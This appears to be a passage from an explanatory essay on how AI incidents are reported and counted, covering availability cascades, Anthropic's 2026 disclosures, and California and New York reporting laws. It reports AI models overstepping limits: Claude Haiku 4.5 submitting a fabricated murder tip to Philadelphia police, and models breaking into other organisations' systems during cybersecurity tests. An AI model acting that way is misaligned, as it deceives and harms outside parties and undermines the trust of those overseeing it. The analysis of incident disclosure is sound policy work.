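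Kuran and Sunstein (1999) were more worried about public alarm. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* starts from the finding that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. When people talk about a danger, others think of it more easily, so it seems more likely and they talk about it too. Some repeat the warning because they assume that so many worried people must know something, while others repeat it to avoid seeming callous. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade.

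Such a cascade can lead to new laws. One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a chemical waste dump. Alarm about it in the late 1970s helped produce the Superfund law of 1980, which paid for cleaning up such sites across the country. They argue that the evidence of harm to residents was much weaker than the alarm suggested. They wanted regulators to have more protection from sudden public demands, and the public to have better information on how risks compare.

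People have many chances to make this mistake with AI incidents, because a single incident can have dozens of reports. A reader who saw ten of them could easily remember several incidents instead of one.

However, public alarm isn't always exaggerated, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that these cascades can do good. People who use a product may notice harm before experts do. Rowe and colleagues sorted Reddit posts about harms from AI into categories, which covered the risks on experts' lists and also included harms those lists had missed, such as particular kinds of privacy violation. Complaints also grew about employers who introduced AI before it was ready, and about grief when companies discontinued AI companions.

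Rowe and colleagues treat the posts as clues rather than proof. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and better educated than the public. When the researchers checked a sample of the posts their software had selected, only 70% described harm from AI. The posts are therefore good enough for deciding what to investigate, but not for estimating how common a harm is.

Publicity may also matter more for individuals harmed by AI than for organisations. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that harmed organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. An individual with a justified complaint may have few ways to get a company's attention other than making enough people angry.

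### A false tip in Philadelphia

A 2026 incident at Anthropic shows what disclosing a failure quickly can and can't achieve. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form as if it might have information about one of them.

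The police site marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Two days later, the police publicly called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They also said their safeguards didn't make it any less serious for an AI system to present made-up information as a person's knowledge of a killing.

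The police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic didn't know about it for the first 72 of those days, so faster reporting could have saved at most nine days. Only better monitoring could have avoided the rest of the delay.

On 9 October, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of unintended behaviour and says the cases had minimal impact. It doesn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A company that reports a failure promptly may therefore have to leave out details, at least until the affected organisations have fixed those weaknesses.

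Reporting a failure quickly can also make the report less complete. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used a quick search because it wanted to report soon. The search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident in them. A company that reports early may have to correct its report later, which gives journalists a second bad story about the same failures.

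The strongest argument for disclosing failures despite that drawback is that other people can act on what they learn. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial protects a company's reputation but doesn't remove the danger, and that it delays information regulators and the public need to limit that danger. Their data cover how organisations responded to incidents but not whether prompt disclosure reduced harm, so this argument rests on safety theory.

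Aviation offers a successful precedent for reporting failures. Richards and colleagues note that shared accident databases get much of the credit for making commercial flights safer, but specialist investigators supply the details in those databases. AI incidents rarely get that kind of investigation. The AI Incident Database began recording official responses in 2023, and only 5.8% of new incidents since then have had one. The 2018 Uber crash was an exception, with official investigations detailed enough for a researcher to identify 24 separate sources of risk.

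It is less clear whether prompt disclosure also protects acceptance. In the refusal example, if three incidents each made 6% of people refuse and the company reported them ten steps apart, the effect of each would fade before the next. If the company hid them and all three came out together, refusal would jump from 4% to 22% and pass the tipping point. But if three incidents happened in one week, delaying some of the reports would protect acceptance better in the same model, and an incident that nobody ever discovered would not reduce acceptance. A company that cared only about its reputation might therefore risk keeping incidents secret, so the case for disclosure has to rest mainly on the safety of the people who might otherwise be harmed.

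### More reports without more harm

Two American states have passed laws requiring AI companies to report some failures. California requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

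New York's deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Developers have only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

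The false tip probably wouldn't have qualified as a critical safety incident in New York. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists four kinds. Two involve death or injury, either after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or after its developer loses control of it. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a risk much more likely. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Claude's tip injured nobody, and the false information went to the police, not Anthropic.

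If the tip had qualified, Anthropic's nine days would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one that began on the day of discovery. Neither deadline would have covered the 72 days before discovery. A company that rarely checks its records will discover and report fewer incidents, so a high count can be a sign of good monitoring.

The laws will increase the number of reports even if AI causes no more harm than before, because developers must now report incidents they could previously have kept private. New York also lets the public report incidents, and an incident that developers must report in both states could be counted twice.

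Shorter deadlines can also temporarily raise the number of reported incidents. Suppose one incident happens every month and developers report each one two months later. If a deadline of a few days takes effect on 1 January, that year's count will include its own 12 incidents plus the two from the previous November and December, for a total of 14. The following year's count will return to 12.

Because the definitions are narrow, the counts may also be small enough to vary noticeably by chance. If a state receives two reports a year on average and incidents happen independently, it has about a 14% chance of receiving four or more in a given year. A news outlet could then truthfully report that serious AI incidents had doubled, even though the underlying risk hadn't changed.

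The public may see many of these incidents at once. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that companies' reports to California might not be accessible to the public, and the law restricts access to reports about models that developers use internally. But from 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the state legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first yearly report is due a year later. If people respond to incidents as they do in the refusal example, a year of bad news in one document could have more effect than the same news spread over 12 months.

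### Uses, miles and near misses

To interpret a count of incidents, readers need a denominator, such as the number of times people used the system. In this invented example, a reporting law takes effect between the two years:

| | Year before the law | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 125 million |
| Harmful events | 20 | 20 |
| Share of events reported | 25% | 75% |
| Reports of harm | 5 | 15 |
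| Reports per 10 million uses | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Harmful events per 10 million uses | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Reports triple even though total harm stays the same and each use becomes safer. Dividing reports by the number of uses isn't enough to reveal this, because reports per use still more than double. Readers would also need to know what share of harmful events gets reported, which an auditor could estimate by checking a random sample of a company's records.

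Comparing reports of harm with reports of near misses could help when nobody knows what share of harmful events developers report. Suppose there were 200 near misses each year, and developers reported the same share of near misses as of harmful events. They would report 50 near misses in the first year and 150 in the second. Both years would have one report of harm for every ten reports of near misses, which correctly suggests that events were no more likely to end in harm in the second year. The method fails if a law raises the share of harmful events that developers report but not the share of near misses, as a law that covers only severe incidents might.

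The right denominator for a failure rate depends on the product. For self-driving cars it might be miles driven, ideally with the crash rate compared to that of human drivers on the same kinds of road. But if a robotaxi company doubled the miles its cars drove without passengers, crashes per mile could stay the same while crashes per ride rose. Passengers would care more about the risk per ride, and pedestrians about the risk per mile.

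The choice of denominator can greatly change a rate. Anthropic's quick search for break-ins found three incidents in about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. Its later search found four in about 481 million records of many kinds, or one in 120 million. The second rate makes the models look about 2,500 times safer, mostly because it includes a huge number of records in which a break-in was never likely. The most useful denominator for the risk of a break-in would be the number of tests in which the model really had internet access.

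New York's reports won't have to include any such figure. According to IRMI, a publisher that covers risk and insurance, they must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state could publish much more informative totals if it also asked developers how many times the model had performed the same kind of task and how many near misses they had found.
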